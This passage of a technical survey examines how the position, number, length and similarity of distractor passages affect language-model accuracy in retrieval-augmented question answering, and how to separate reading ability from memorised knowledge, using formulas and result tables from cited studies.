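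The effect of the gold document's position varies between experiments. *The Powerless Noise* (2026), a reproduction with Llama 2 and MPT, reports that accuracy was highest when the gold document was next to the question and lowest when it was in the middle. In *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, Hutter, Rau and colleagues compared four models with three kinds of distractor. Liu, Gu and colleagues cite them as finding that the direction of the bias depends on the model family. Putting the best retrieved passage first would therefore help some models and hurt others.

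### Where the curve comes from

One family of explanations points to the structure of the transformer. In each layer, a token takes a weighted average of itself and the tokens before it, and the model adds the result to what the token already held (the residual connection). Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works out what this does before any training, when the weights are about equal. Token $i$ then gives weight $1/i$ to itself and to each earlier token. If $M$ is the matrix of these weights, $I$ the identity matrix and $\alpha$ the share that comes from the average, one layer acts as

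$$N = (1-\alpha)I + \alpha M,$$

and $H$ layers act as $N^H$. Its bottom row gives the influence of every token on the last one. Take three tokens, two layers and $\alpha = 1/2$. The influences are 0.32 for the first token, 0.24 for the second and 0.44 for the third, which is already a small U. The first token gains because it feeds into every later one, and the last gains because it keeps half of itself in each layer. Without the residual connection ($\alpha = 1$) the figures are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, so only the advantage of the start is left.

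Chowdhury measured the same kind of U in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, with and without positional encoding, and found that the broad shape persisted after training. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) adds positional encoding to the calculation and closely matches measured influence in 30 combinations of model and dataset. Chowdhury states that influence differs from accuracy. The right-hand side of the U poses another difficulty, because the theory places the spike on the last token, which in the standard prompt comes after the question, some way past the last passage.

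The other family of explanations starts from what training rewards. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, trained small models from scratch on psychological memory tests using lists of 64 random nouns. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to begin with its first items. Models that had to recall only the last few words did best on the most recent ones. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks produced a U-shaped curve. On this account, the curve is a sensible response to mixed demands. Ordinary text presumably makes both demands, since some predictions depend on the previous sentence and others on something pages earlier.

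These explanations are compatible, and the experiments suggest that both are partly right. Salvatore and colleagues found no advantage for the start in T5, which had the same training task but has an encoder that can look in both directions, and this suggests that structure matters. Liu and colleagues had a similar result in 2023 with Flan-UL2, which also has such an encoder and had a gap of only 1.9 points on inputs no longer than those it was trained on. Behera and colleagues tested 800 of the original questions and found a 5.2-point advantage for the start in a 2.8-billion-parameter transformer but none in two Mamba models of similar size. Mamba also reads only from left to right, which complicates the structural explanation. All three models favoured the end, by 7.5 to 10.5 points. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026)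 combines the two explanations mathematically. In its framework, training determines which positions gain influence, and the residual connection separately favours the end.

### Training on shuffled passages

The strongest evidence for the role of training data comes from an attempt to remove the curve. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, asked what an ideal reader would learn about position from a given set of training examples. Let $r_j$ be the weight it puts on the passage $x_j$ in slot $j$ as the source of the answer to question $q$. Then

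$$r_j \propto \pi(j)\cdot\frac{P_{\text{gold}}(x_j)}{P_{\text{distractor},\,j}(x_j)},$$

where $\pi(j)$ is how often the gold document sits in slot $j$ during training, $P_{\text{gold}}(x_j)$ is the probability that a gold document for the question looks like $x_j$, and $P_{\text{distractor},\,j}(x_j)$ is the probability that a distractor in slot $j$ looks like it. The sign $\propto$ means that the weights are then scaled to add up to 1. If the gold document is equally likely to be anywhere and the distractors are shuffled, nothing here depends on the slot and the ideal reader ignores position.

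Retrievers return passages in order of rank, with the most convincing distractors first. Suppose that a passage that looks like an answer is ten times as likely to be gold as to be a distractor in a late slot, but only twice as likely in the first slot, because convincing distractors are concentrated there. An ideal reader then gives the passage one-fifth as much weight (before normalisation) in the first slot as in the late slot. The standard test data also list distractors in decreasing order of relevance, so a flat curve of accuracy against gold position is not optimal for a reader trained on such inputs.

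Ma and colleagues confirmed the prediction by fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on the same questions with the passages in different orders. The model's accuracy with the gold document first was 53.3% after training on passages in retrieval order and 62.2% after training on shuffled passages.

Their own method, Exchangeable Self-Distillation, puts the gold document in a random slot among 20 and shuffles the hard distractors. The model then learns to reproduce the answer that it gives when it sees the gold document alone, so the training needs to know which passage is gold but doesn't need the correct answer. For Vicuna-7B it took 2,287 examples and 51 minutes on one graphics processor. A second language model graded the answers, because matching strings would have favoured the longer answers of the untrained version. These are the accuracies on 452 questions with 20 passages:

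| Vicuna-7B | First | 5th | 10th | 15th | Last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, before | 62.8 | 53.3 | 52.2 | 51.3 | 63.5 | 12.2 |
| Original prompt, after | 58.4 | 61.5 | 64.6 | 68.1 | 73.9 | 15.5 |
| Short-answer prompt, before | 59.1 | 48.7 | 48.0 | 46.5 | 62.4 | 15.9 |
| Short-answer prompt, after | 57.5 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 65.5 | 8.0 |

The dip in the middle is gone under both prompts. But under the original prompt the position gap grew, because accuracy now rises steadily from the first position to the last. Ma and colleagues attribute this trend to the way the model encodes distance, and it disappeared in a version of Vicuna built for longer inputs. They recommend reporting average accuracy and accuracy at the worst position, which rose in all 12 of their comparisons, on six models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A method could shrink the gap by lowering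 accuracy at the two ends, but that would not raise accuracy at the worst position. Nobody has shown that the method helps the largest models, whose gaps are already small.

### What a flat curve leaves open

A large gap clearly shows that a reader is sensitive to order, since only the order changed. Liu and colleagues made a small gap a condition for claiming that a model uses long inputs robustly. This condition is necessary but weak, because bad readers can meet it. A model that ignores the passages and answers from memory has a flat curve, as does a model that can't do the task at all. The smallest transformer in a size comparison by Behera and colleagues answered fewer than 1% of questions even with the gold document alone, so its accuracy had almost no room to vary with position.

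A curve can also be flat because the test is too easy. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, inserted 20 invented snippets of dialogue into the script of the TV series *Friends* and asked 26 questions about them, such as which ice cream flavour Monica likes best. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all 26 correctly at every length tested, up to about 92% of its limit of roughly a million tokens. McKinnon concludes that this model does not show the 2023 effect for simple facts. But each snippet was the only passage that answered its question, and McKinnon notes that the test included no competing or conflicting facts. Nearly all later multi-document tests are harder in that respect.

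Averages can also hide order effects. Suppose a model answers 500 questions with the gold document in each of two positions, and gets 40 right only at the first position and another 40 right only at the second. Its accuracy is the same at both positions, yet the order determined whether it answered 80 of the questions (16%) correctly. Counting these flips takes no extra model runs, since the experimenter already has both answers to every question.

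The curve records only right and wrong answers and doesn't show why a particular item fails, so Liu, Gu and colleagues examined the answers themselves. In one case, with the gold document last, the model was asked who operates Dresden's main railway station and named the operator of the Munich underground, which appeared in a distractor. The researchers searched the passages for the text of every wrong answer. On INFOSEEK, 30.1% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers appeared in a distractor but not in the gold document when the gold document came first, and 56.5% did when it came last. The method is rough because a wrong answer that appears in both the gold document and a distractor has no identifiable source, and one that paraphrases a distractor looks like an invention.

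## Experiments that change the other documents

Readers copy many of their wrong answers from distractors, so these passages seem to compete with the gold document as well as make it harder to find. The simplest way to study this is to add more distractors. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the long-input version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.6% with the gold document alone. Its average score across the first, middle and last positions of the gold document was 66.8% with 10 passages, 64.3% with 20 and 62.7% with 30. The first nine distractors lowered accuracy by about 22 points, and the next twenty by only about 4.

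It is hard to tell why adding distractors affects accuracy, because it changes three things at once. The input gets longer, the model has more passages to choose from, and more plausible wrong answers compete with the right one. The first nine distractors are also those the retriever ranked highest. The cause matters in practice because a model that handles long inputs badly needs different training, whereas a model that is misled by plausible wrong passages may just need a more precise retriever.

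### More passages at the same length

*More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the total length fixed. It used MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions that each come with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs. Two to four of these hold the necessary facts, and the rest are on related topics. Levy and colleagues removed distractors to go from 20 documents to 15, 10, 8 and finally just the supporting ones, each time restoring the original length by extending the remaining documents with neighbouring text from the same Wikipedia articles. The supporting facts stayed in about the same places. If length were the only difficulty, the scores should not have changed.

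For most models, the F1 score changed with the number of documents. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, so the answer "Wilhelm Röntgen" gets 0.8 when the reference is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 generally scored 5 to 10% higher with fewer documents, though the effect was weaker in their small versions than in their large ones. Qwen2 scored about the same throughout. Memory can't explain the results, because all six models had an F1 of 0.05 or less without any documents.

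This design doesn't completely isolate the number of documents. When 20 documents become 3 at the same total length, each is about seven times as long, including the ones that hold the facts. The distracting text also comes from 3 articles instead of 20, so there are fewer competing subjects. The 5 to 10% loss is probably best read as the effect of having many separate documents on related topics.

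### The length of the gold document

Lengthening the supporting documents may itself help the model. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) kept the distractors fixed at roughly 20,000 tokens and used three sizes of gold document. For Google queries, the small version was the sentence with the answer, the medium version was the paragraph around it, and the large version added four paragraphs on each side. They built similar versions for biomedical questions and mathematics problems, and tested seven models.

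Longer gold documents gave higher scores on all three sets. On the biomedical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 48% with the small version, 62% with the medium and 73% with the large, while GPT-4o scored 77% with the small version and 98% with the large. Without distractors, both models scored at least 96% with either the small or the large version, so the small version was sufficient to answer the questions. Position also affected accuracy more when the gold document was short. When the gold document moved from the start of the input to near the end, Gemini's accuracy fell from 94% to 33% with the small version, but only from 84% to 65% with the large.

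But these versions differ in more than length. The large biomedical version contains the database rows that the answer came from, so it states the answer several times. Position mattered less for the Google queries, which are closest to the standard test, perhaps because the questions are easier and the models can answer many of them without the documents. Bianchi and colleagues also point out that a longer gold document makes up a larger share of the input, which they did not control. Still, gold documents also vary in length in Liu and colleagues' data, and this may explain some of the difference between easy and hard questions.

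### Strong and weak competitors at equal length

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, held the number and length of the passages fixed and varied only how strongly the distractors compete. For each question, drawn from SQuAD, they built two inputs of 20 snippets with 50 words each, both containing the same gold snippet. In the hard input, the other 19 snippets are the highest-ranked results of BM25, a retriever that scores passages by the words they share with the question. In the control input, 4 are high-ranked and 15 come from far down the ranking. The low-ranked snippets are ordinary SQuAD text, so they do not look out of place. A filter excluded any distractor that contained the answer string.

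Repantis and colleagues tested two small readers, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Exact match is the percentage of outputs identical to an accepted answer, ignoring details such as capitalization.

| Reader | Score | Gold only | 19 hard | 4 hard, 15 weak | Gain from weaker distractors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Exact match | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 | +6.0 (1.0 to 11.0) |
| Phi-2 | F1 | 0.704 | 0.459 | 0.516 | +0.057 (0.016 to 0.099) |
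| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Exact match | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 | +4.5 (−0.5 to 9.5) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | F1 | 0.683 | 0.387 | 0.455 | +0.068 (0.015 to 0.122) |

The standard test counts an output as accurate if it contains the answer anywhere. Accuracy on this measure rose by 7 points for Phi-2 and 9 for Qwen. Competition between documents therefore does some harm that length and number cannot explain, although the interval for Qwen's change in exact match includes zero.

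Weaker distractors restored only 21% of the exact-match points that Phi-2 had lost and 15% of those that Qwen had lost. The rest of the loss can't be attributed to input length and the number of documents, because the control input still contained four hard distractors, and a few of those may cause most of the loss.

The effect also depends on snippet length. With 80 words per snippet, Qwen's gain in exact match disappeared and its gain in F1 fell to 0.020. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer snippets keep more of the text that supports the answer, which makes the right snippet easier to recognise. But longer snippets also seem to make the exact answer harder to extract. With the gold snippet alone, Qwen's exact match was 51.5% at 50 words and 31.0% at 80.

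### The first few hard distractors

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) varied the share of hard distractors from 0 to 100% at each of six fixed input lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They took questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and the multi-hop HotpotQA, and put the gold passage in a random place in the input. They found the hard distractors with a BM25 search and used GPT-4o mini to remove those that gave the answer in any wording. The rest of the input was either random Wikipedia passages or a short repeated text ("The grass is green. The sky is blue."). Each combination had 200 questions, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers. On HotpotQA, string matching would have rejected 36 of 200 answers that were correct.

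For Natural Questions with 128,000 tokens and the repeated filler, accuracy in per cent was:

| Model | 0% hard | 1% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 100% | Share of the loss in the first 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 85.5 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 66.0 | 62.0 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 69.0 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 41.0 | 32.5 | 63% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 84.5 | 82.0 | 77.5 | 50% |

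The last column, which Gao and colleagues call the drop ratio, divides the accuracy loss over the first 10% by the loss over the whole range. For Llama, the ratio is 14.5 points out of 25, or 58%. If every hard distractor did the same harm, the ratio would be 10%. (Gao and colleagues attribute the 58% to Qwen2.5-7B in their text, but it matches their accuracy figures for Llama.) With 200 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, so the differences between the three ratios mean little.

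The pattern is common but not universal. For Qwen3-Next-80B at the same length, the first 10% accounted for 32% of the loss on TriviaQA and 22% on PopQA. With 4,000 tokens, Llama lost nothing on Natural Questions over the first 10%. Passages in these inputs are 100 to 150 tokens long, so 10% is about three hard distractors in the shortest input and about a hundred in the longest. Even 1% of the longest input is about ten passages, as many as the smallest version of the original test contains.

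#### Why the curve falls early

Gao and colleagues explain the shape with the arithmetic of attention. For each pair of tokens, a transformer computes a score called a logit. It then exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, so that the attention weights add up to 1. Consider the last token of the input, from which the model begins its answer, and assume that all tokens of one kind have the same logit. The symbols are:

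- $T_g$, $T_d$ and $T_o$: the number of tokens in the gold passage, in the distractors and in everything else (the question and the instruction)
- $p$: the share of distractor tokens that belong to hard distractors
- $z$: the logit of a gold token
- $\Delta_h$, $\Delta_e$ and $\Delta_o$: the margins, meaning how far below $z$ the logits of hard distractors, filler and other tokens lie

The attention on the gold passage is its part of the total:

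$$\alpha(p) = \frac{T_g e^{z}}{T_g e^{z} + (1-p)\,T_d e^{z-\Delta_e} + p\,T_d e^{z-\Delta_h} + T_o e^{z-\Delta_o}}.$$

Dividing the top and the bottom by $T_g e^{z}$ gives

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1+(1-p)a+pb+c},$$

$$a = \frac{T_d}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_e},\quad b = \frac{T_d}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_h},\quad c = \frac{T_o}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_o}.$$

Here $a$ is the pull of the distractors if all are filler, $b$ is their pull if all are hard, and $c$ is the pull of the question and the instruction. Hard distractors resemble the question more, so their margin is smaller and $b$ is larger than $a$. The denominator grows linearly with $p$, so its reciprocal falls steeply at first and then levels off.

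If the input is so long that $a$ and $b$ are far above 1 and $c$, the formula reduces to

$$\frac{\alpha(p)}{\alpha(0)} \approx \frac{1}{1+p\left(\frac{b}{a}-1\right)}, \qquad \frac{b}{a} = e^{\Delta_e-\Delta_h}.$$

Suppose the gap between the two margins is 4. Then $b/a = e^4 \approx 55$, so each hard token gets as much attention as 55 filler tokens. With 10% hard distractors, the gold passage keeps $1/(1+0.1\times 54)$, or about 16%, of its original attention. With 100% it keeps about 2%, so most of the loss comes from the first tenth of the hard distractors.

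Gao and colleagues studied the 1 to 2% of Llama-3.1-8B's attention heads (the units that compute attention) that do most to find relevant text. In these heads, the margin was 7 to 10 for the repeated filler and 2 to 3 for hard distractors, an average gap of 5.83. The gap shrank from 8.0 with 1% hard distractors to 4.1 with 90%, so the first few hard distractors had the greatest advantage over the filler.

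The approximation probably exaggerates the loss. Gao and colleagues leave $T_g$ out of $a$ and $b$, which doesn't change $b/a$ but makes both look much larger than 1. For a gold passage of 125 tokens among 128,000, with margins of 8.5 and 2.5, $a$ is only about 0.2. After the first 10% of hard distractors, the gold passage then keeps 13% of its original attention under the full formula, ignoring $c$, and 2% under the approximation, so the curve still falls early. Keeping $T_g$ may also explain why longer gold documents are easier to find, since doubling $T_g$ halves $a$ and $b$ if the extra tokens attract as much attention as the others.

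Llama's accuracy fell from 87% to 62%, much less than the formula predicts for attention, so the formula can explain the shape of the accuracy curve but not the size of the drop. Gao and colleagues also tried to sharpen Llama's attention by dividing all logits by 0.9, which should favour the gold passage, but this lowered accuracy at every share of hard distractors.

#### Removing distractors again

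If a few hard distractors cause most of the loss in accuracy, removing only some of the hard distractors in an input should help little. Gao and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with two inputs of about 131,000 tokens. The first was 80% hard distractors and 20% random ones, and the second was 20% hard and 80% random. The researchers removed only hard passages from the first and only random passages from the second, in steps of about 20,000 tokens. Down to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by about the same amount for both inputs, so the gain came from shortening the input. The first input did better only at the last step, to 27,000 tokens, when hard distractors made up 3% of it and 97% of the second.

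Length also matters, at least in inputs with many hard distractors. When Gao and colleagues shortened inputs while keeping the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%, accuracy rose and the three curves nearly overlapped.

#### The repeated filler

The repeated text makes the left end of these curves too favourable. In an input that consists of one gold passage and a thousand copies of remarks about grass and sky, the gold passage is the only thing that looks like an encyclopedia, and a model could spot it without considering the question. The results on Natural Questions show how much the kind of filler matters. Each cell gives accuracy with 4,000 tokens and then with 128,000:

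| Model | Repeated text | Random passages | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 → 87.0 | 88.5 → 82.5 | 82.5 → 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5 → 68.0 | 78.5 → 44.5 | 74.0 → 32.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93.0 → 91.5 | 94.0 → 91.5 | 88.0 → 77.5 |

Llama lost 2, 6 or 20.5 points from the same increase in length, depending on what filled the added space. Qwen2.5-7B lost a lot in every column, so length itself seems to be a problem for that model.

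Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, found the same kind of shortcut with invented biographies. They hid the relevant biographies either among other biographies or in essays by the programmer Paul Graham. A version of Qwen2.5-7B built for long inputs did better when the biographies were hidden in essays, by 7.9% on simple lookups and by 28.3% and 88.9% on harder tasks that required retrieving more facts. They also found that accuracy fell as distractors became denser in an input of fixed length, which agrees with Gao and colleagues.

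The early drop does not depend on the repeated filler. With random passages as the filler, the first 10% of hard distractors accounted for 83% of Llama's loss, 96% of Qwen2.5-7B's and 63% of Qwen3-Next-80B's. These shares are higher than with the repeated text, although random passages presumably attract more attention, which should make the curve less steep under the formula. The difference may be noise.

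### How distracting a single passage is

In all these experiments, a distractor counts as hard because a retriever ranked it highly, which says nothing directly about its effect on a reader. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure that effect for one passage at a time. They give the model a question $q$ and a passage $x$ that does not answer it, with the instruction to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

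$$DE_q(x) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, x).$$

It ranges from 0 to 1 and takes little compute, because the model only processes the prompt and doesn't generate any text.

One of their examples asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. A distractor, written by a language model, says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. This distractor had a distracting effect of 1.00 on Falcon-3-3B, and when given both passages, the model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. When the distractor was instead a passage about other Willie Nelson songs in films, which had an effect of 0.34, the model answered correctly.

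Amiraz and colleagues tested whether the measure predicts real errors by putting one distractor next to the gold passage from Natural Questions, in both orders, and averaging the two results. Across seven models, distractors with an effect below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and those with an effect above 0.8 lowered it by 6 points (Llama-3.3-70B) to 11 points. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that competition between passages matters by itself, because an input of two passages is neither long nor crowded.

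Search engines also tend to return distracting passages. Among passages without the answer, the average distracting effect fell steadily from the first rank to the twentieth. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results, made the top few more distracting. Passages that a good retriever wrongly ranks highly presumably have much in common with those that mislead the model answering the question. If so, a single-gold test gets harder when it is built with a better retriever, and scores from tests with different retrievers aren't comparable.

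A passage's distracting effect seems to depend on the model more than Amiraz and colleagues claim. They argue that it is an intrinsic property of the passage that depends little on the model, but the rank correlation between models ranged from 0.47 to 0.76, and the passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* had an effect of 1.00 on two of the models and 0.04 on Llama-3.3-70B.

The model's memory also affects the measure. If a model sees only the extract about Chandrasekhar and is asked who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, it may ignore the instruction and answer "Röntgen" from memory. The extract would then score high for distracting effect even though it did not distract the model. Amiraz and colleagues respond that they use the measure only to rank passages for the same question, where memory affects all passages about equally. But their limits of 0.8 and 0.2 apply across questions,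 so some passages in the hard group may be there because of memory. That would probably make the measured harm from hard distractors too small, since a model that knows the answer is harder to mislead.

### Random passages

Distractors can also be unrelated to the question. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment with random Wikipedia documents as distractors, and every model scored higher than with retrieved ones. They note that simple rules, such as choosing the passage that shares the most words with the question, can often find the gold document among random ones. A model may therefore score well with random distractors by doing little more than matching words.

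Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) found in *The Power of Noise* that passages on the topic of the question but without the answer lowered accuracy, as expected, but random passages raised it by up to 35% over the gold document alone in some settings. The second result attracted attention because it suggested that adding irrelevant text might improve a search product.

The conditions were unusual by today's standards. The models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and Cuconasu and colleagues had compressed them to 4 bits per parameter to save memory. The prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if no document contained it, and the program cut off every output after 15 tokens. The whole prompt was plain text, even for models trained to expect a chat format.

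*The Powerless Noise* reproduced the gain from random passages under the original conditions with Llama 2 and MPT. It then added four newer models (Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Qwen2.5), used the chat format, allowed 100 tokens of output and dropped the five-token limit from the prompt. Accuracy with the gold document alone went up, and the benefit of random passages disappeared for several of the newer models and became much weaker for Llama 3. Truncated and malformed outputs accounted for a substantial part of the original errors. For example, a model that starts with "According to the provided documents, the first Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to" uses about 15 tokens before reaching Röntgen. The random passages seem to have compensated for a baseline that was too low.

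A later result looks similar but is weaker evidence. When Levy and colleagues replaced the related distractors with random paragraphs, their large models did better as the number of documents rose. But those inputs were probably all the same length, so adding random paragraphs would have left less room for distracting text from the supporting articles. The result would then show that random text does less harm than related text, which is not in dispute, but not that it is better than no extra text. Amiraz and colleagues found that even weak distractors lowered the accuracy of all seven models. On current evidence, random passages are mostly harmless in short inputs, and there is little reason to add them on purpose.

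### Describing the distractors

A score from a test with one gold passage can't be interpreted without a description of the distractors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, which placed one gold passage in 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B answered 68% of the Natural Questions items correctly when the rest was repeated text, 44.5% when it was random passages and 32.5% when it was hard distractors. Llama-3.1-8B did better in all three conditions, but it scored 62% with hard distractors, which is lower than Qwen's 68% with repeated text. Someone who compared those two scores without knowing the distractors would wrongly conclude that Qwen was the better reader.

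Besides the number and source of the passages, a reader of the score needs to know which retriever chose the distractors, from which ranks, how long they and the gold document are, and how the builder checked that the distractors lack the answer. The reader also needs to know the limit on output length, as the history of experiments with random passages shows. Accuracy with the gold document and a single hard distractor would be a useful extra figure, because it takes only two short prompts per question (one for each order) and shows how much accuracy is lost before the input gets long.

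## Experiments that separate reading from memory

A model may be able to answer some of the questions without any passages, and even a complete description of the distractors does not show how many. Liu and colleagues report that, in the original test, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from memory and 88.3% when given only the gold document.

### Taking memory out of the score

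Liu and colleagues print both baselines but don't subtract memory from their other scores. The calculation that follows is not theirs. It takes their figures and adds a strong assumption: the passages never cost the model an answer it already knows, and on all other questions the model reads the answer correctly at some rate $r$. With $m$ for closed-book accuracy,

$$\text{accuracy} = m + (1-m)\,r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{\text{accuracy}-m}{1-m}.$$

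For GPT-3.5-Turbo with only the gold document, $r = (0.883-0.561)/(1-0.561)$, or about 0.73. The same steps for the other conditions and models give:

| Model | Closed-book accuracy | $r$, gold document alone | $r$, gold first of 20 | $r$, gold tenth of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 0.73 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
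| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo, LongChat and MPT have oracle accuracies from 81.9% to 88.3% but almost the same $r$. By this calculation, GPT-3.5-Turbo has the highest oracle accuracy only because it can answer more questions from memory. When the gold document is first among 20, GPT-3.5-Turbo is still more accurate than LongChat (75.8% against 68.6%), but LongChat has the higher reading rate.

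A reading rate can't be negative, so the assumption fails for GPT-3.5-Turbo when the gold document is tenth. The model must have lost some answers that it knew. If $s$ is the share of known answers that survive, the formula becomes

$$\text{accuracy} = s\,m + (1-m)\,r,$$

and for the tenth position $0.538 = 0.561\,s + 0.439\,r$. One equation can't fix two unknowns. If the model read nothing, $s$ is 0.96. If it read as well as LongChat did at that position, $s$ is 0.72, and the model lost more than a quarter of what it knew.

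Two likely causes are that the passages contain plausible wrong answers and that the model may have preferred one of them to its own. Hsieh and colleagues examined 712 questions that Vicuna-7B got wrong when the gold document was tenth of 20. In 74% of them, the passage most similar to the response was in the half of the input that received more attention. However, matching by similarity always picks a passage, even when the model invented its answer or remembered it.

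The other likely cause is the prompt, which tells the model to answer "using only the provided search results", whereas the closed-book prompt contains only the question. A model that misses the gold document and follows the instruction should withhold an answer it remembers. Running the same items without the instruction would show how much the instruction matters.

Anyone who has the individual answers doesn't need the formula. Among the questions that the model got right closed-book, the share it still gets right with passages is $s$, and among the rest, the share it now gets right is $r$. This takes no extra model runs. (Hiding only the gold passage and keeping the distractors gives a further baseline.)

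### Known answers that passages overturn

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, measured the loss of known answers directly. The material was 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. GPT-4o answered 74 of them correctly without passages, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 49. Yigit-Sert kept only those and gave each model three passages per question, some from Wikipedia and some that Llama had written to contradict the right answer in a confident, encyclopedic tone. This is the percentage of known answers that each model then got wrong:

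| Passages | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 from Wikipedia | 37.8 | 41.7 |
| 2 from Wikipedia, 1 false | 41.9 | 47.9 |
| 1 from Wikipedia, 2 false | 45.9 | 58.3 |
| 3 false | 56.8 | 56.3 |

One question was how many neurons the human brain has. The model answered 86 billion from memory, and 97 billion when two or three of the passages were false.

Surprisingly, the top row shows that GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 known answers when given passages that were supposed to be correct. Three false passages raised that to 42. Yigit-Sert found the Wikipedia passages by searching for the question and answer together, then cut each to its first three or four sentences, so some of them probably lacked the answer. A second run without passages would also show how many answers change by chance. The samples are small, and the Llama percentages fit 48 questions rather than 49. For GPT-4o, the 19-point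 difference between the top and bottom rows is a better estimate of the harm from false passages than the 56.8%.

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) worked with nanochat, a family of small models whose pre-training text is public, so they could look up what the models had seen. For each question, they searched the 97 million training documents, kept those among the top 100 results that contained the answer string, and had a second language model confirm that the surrounding text answered the question. They labelled a question "supported" if at least one document passed both checks, as was the case for 66.2% of 3,610 Google queries and 70.9% of 10,570 SQuAD questions. The official model with 1.9 billion parameters answered 19.6% of the supported Google queries from memory and 0.8% of the unsupported ones, so the labels seem to be mostly right.

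They then gave another 1.9-billion-parameter version one passage that ranked highly in a search but lacked the answer. Accuracy on the supported Google queries fell from 22.6% with no passage to 19.4%, a net loss of about one correct answer in seven. A language model judged the answers.

A model seems much more likely to keep an answer it already knows when the only passage it sees is the right one. Given the original SQuAD paragraph, the official model answered 68.8% of the unsupported questions correctly. If that is its reading rate, the simple formula (with $s=1$) predicts 74.2% accuracy on the supported questions, where its closed-book accuracy was 17.3%. The measured figure is 73.6%. By exact match, however, the model did better on the supported questions than the formula predicts (67.2% against 60.5%), so familiarity may also help a model find or phrase an answer that it couldn't have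 recalled. The comparison is rough, since supported and unsupported questions probably differ in difficulty.

### Larger models know more

The more questions a model can answer from memory, the less its accuracy can improve when it reads the documents. In nanochat, closed-book accuracy on the supported Google queries rose from under 0.5% with 561 million parameters to about 20% with 1.9 billion and about 25% with 2.2 billion.

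Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, report the same trend for three Llama models on two standard sets, 2WikiMQA (multi-hop questions about Wikipedia) and CWQA (complex web questions). The scores are F1, scaled to 100, without passages and with the 20 passages that BM25 ranked highest:

| Llama model | 2WikiMQA, no passages | 2WikiMQA, 20 passages | CWQA, no passages | CWQA, 20 passages |
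|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 22.2 | 26.4 | 27.5 | 26.0 |
| 3B | 24.3 | 25.3 | 38.8 | 30.1 |
| 8B | 31.0 | 34.3 | 43.5 | 38.3 |

The retrieved passages lowered every model's score on CWQA, by 8.7 points for the 3B model. Some of this drop comes from the retriever, because the 20 passages are not guaranteed to contain the answer. Xu and colleagues also capped the input at 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off some passages.

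Average scores can hide how often a model's answers from memory differ from its answers with passages. Xu and colleagues built a rule that chooses between the two answers by comparing the probability the model assigns to each. It raised the 8B model's average F1 over both sets to 42.6, from 37.3 without passages and 36.3 with them. Choosing between the two could raise the score this much only if each was often the better answer.

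### Dropping the questions a model already knows

One way to reduce the effect of memory is to test each model closed-book, without documents, and remove the questions it answers correctly. Of the 2,655 original questions, this leaves about 1,166 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1,819 for MPT-30B-Instruct, so the two models would answer different sets of questions. Keeping only the questions that every model fails gives them all the same set, but that set is smaller and less typical, and it changes with each new model.

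The remaining questions are not a representative sample either. Gu, Jedidi and Lin counted the training documents that support each answer. In the larger nanochat models, closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high for answers with more than 50 supporting documents as for answers with one to five. Filtering therefore selects for rare facts. Accuracy with a supporting passage also rose with frequency, though less steeply, so a reading rate measured on the remaining questions is probably too low for common facts.

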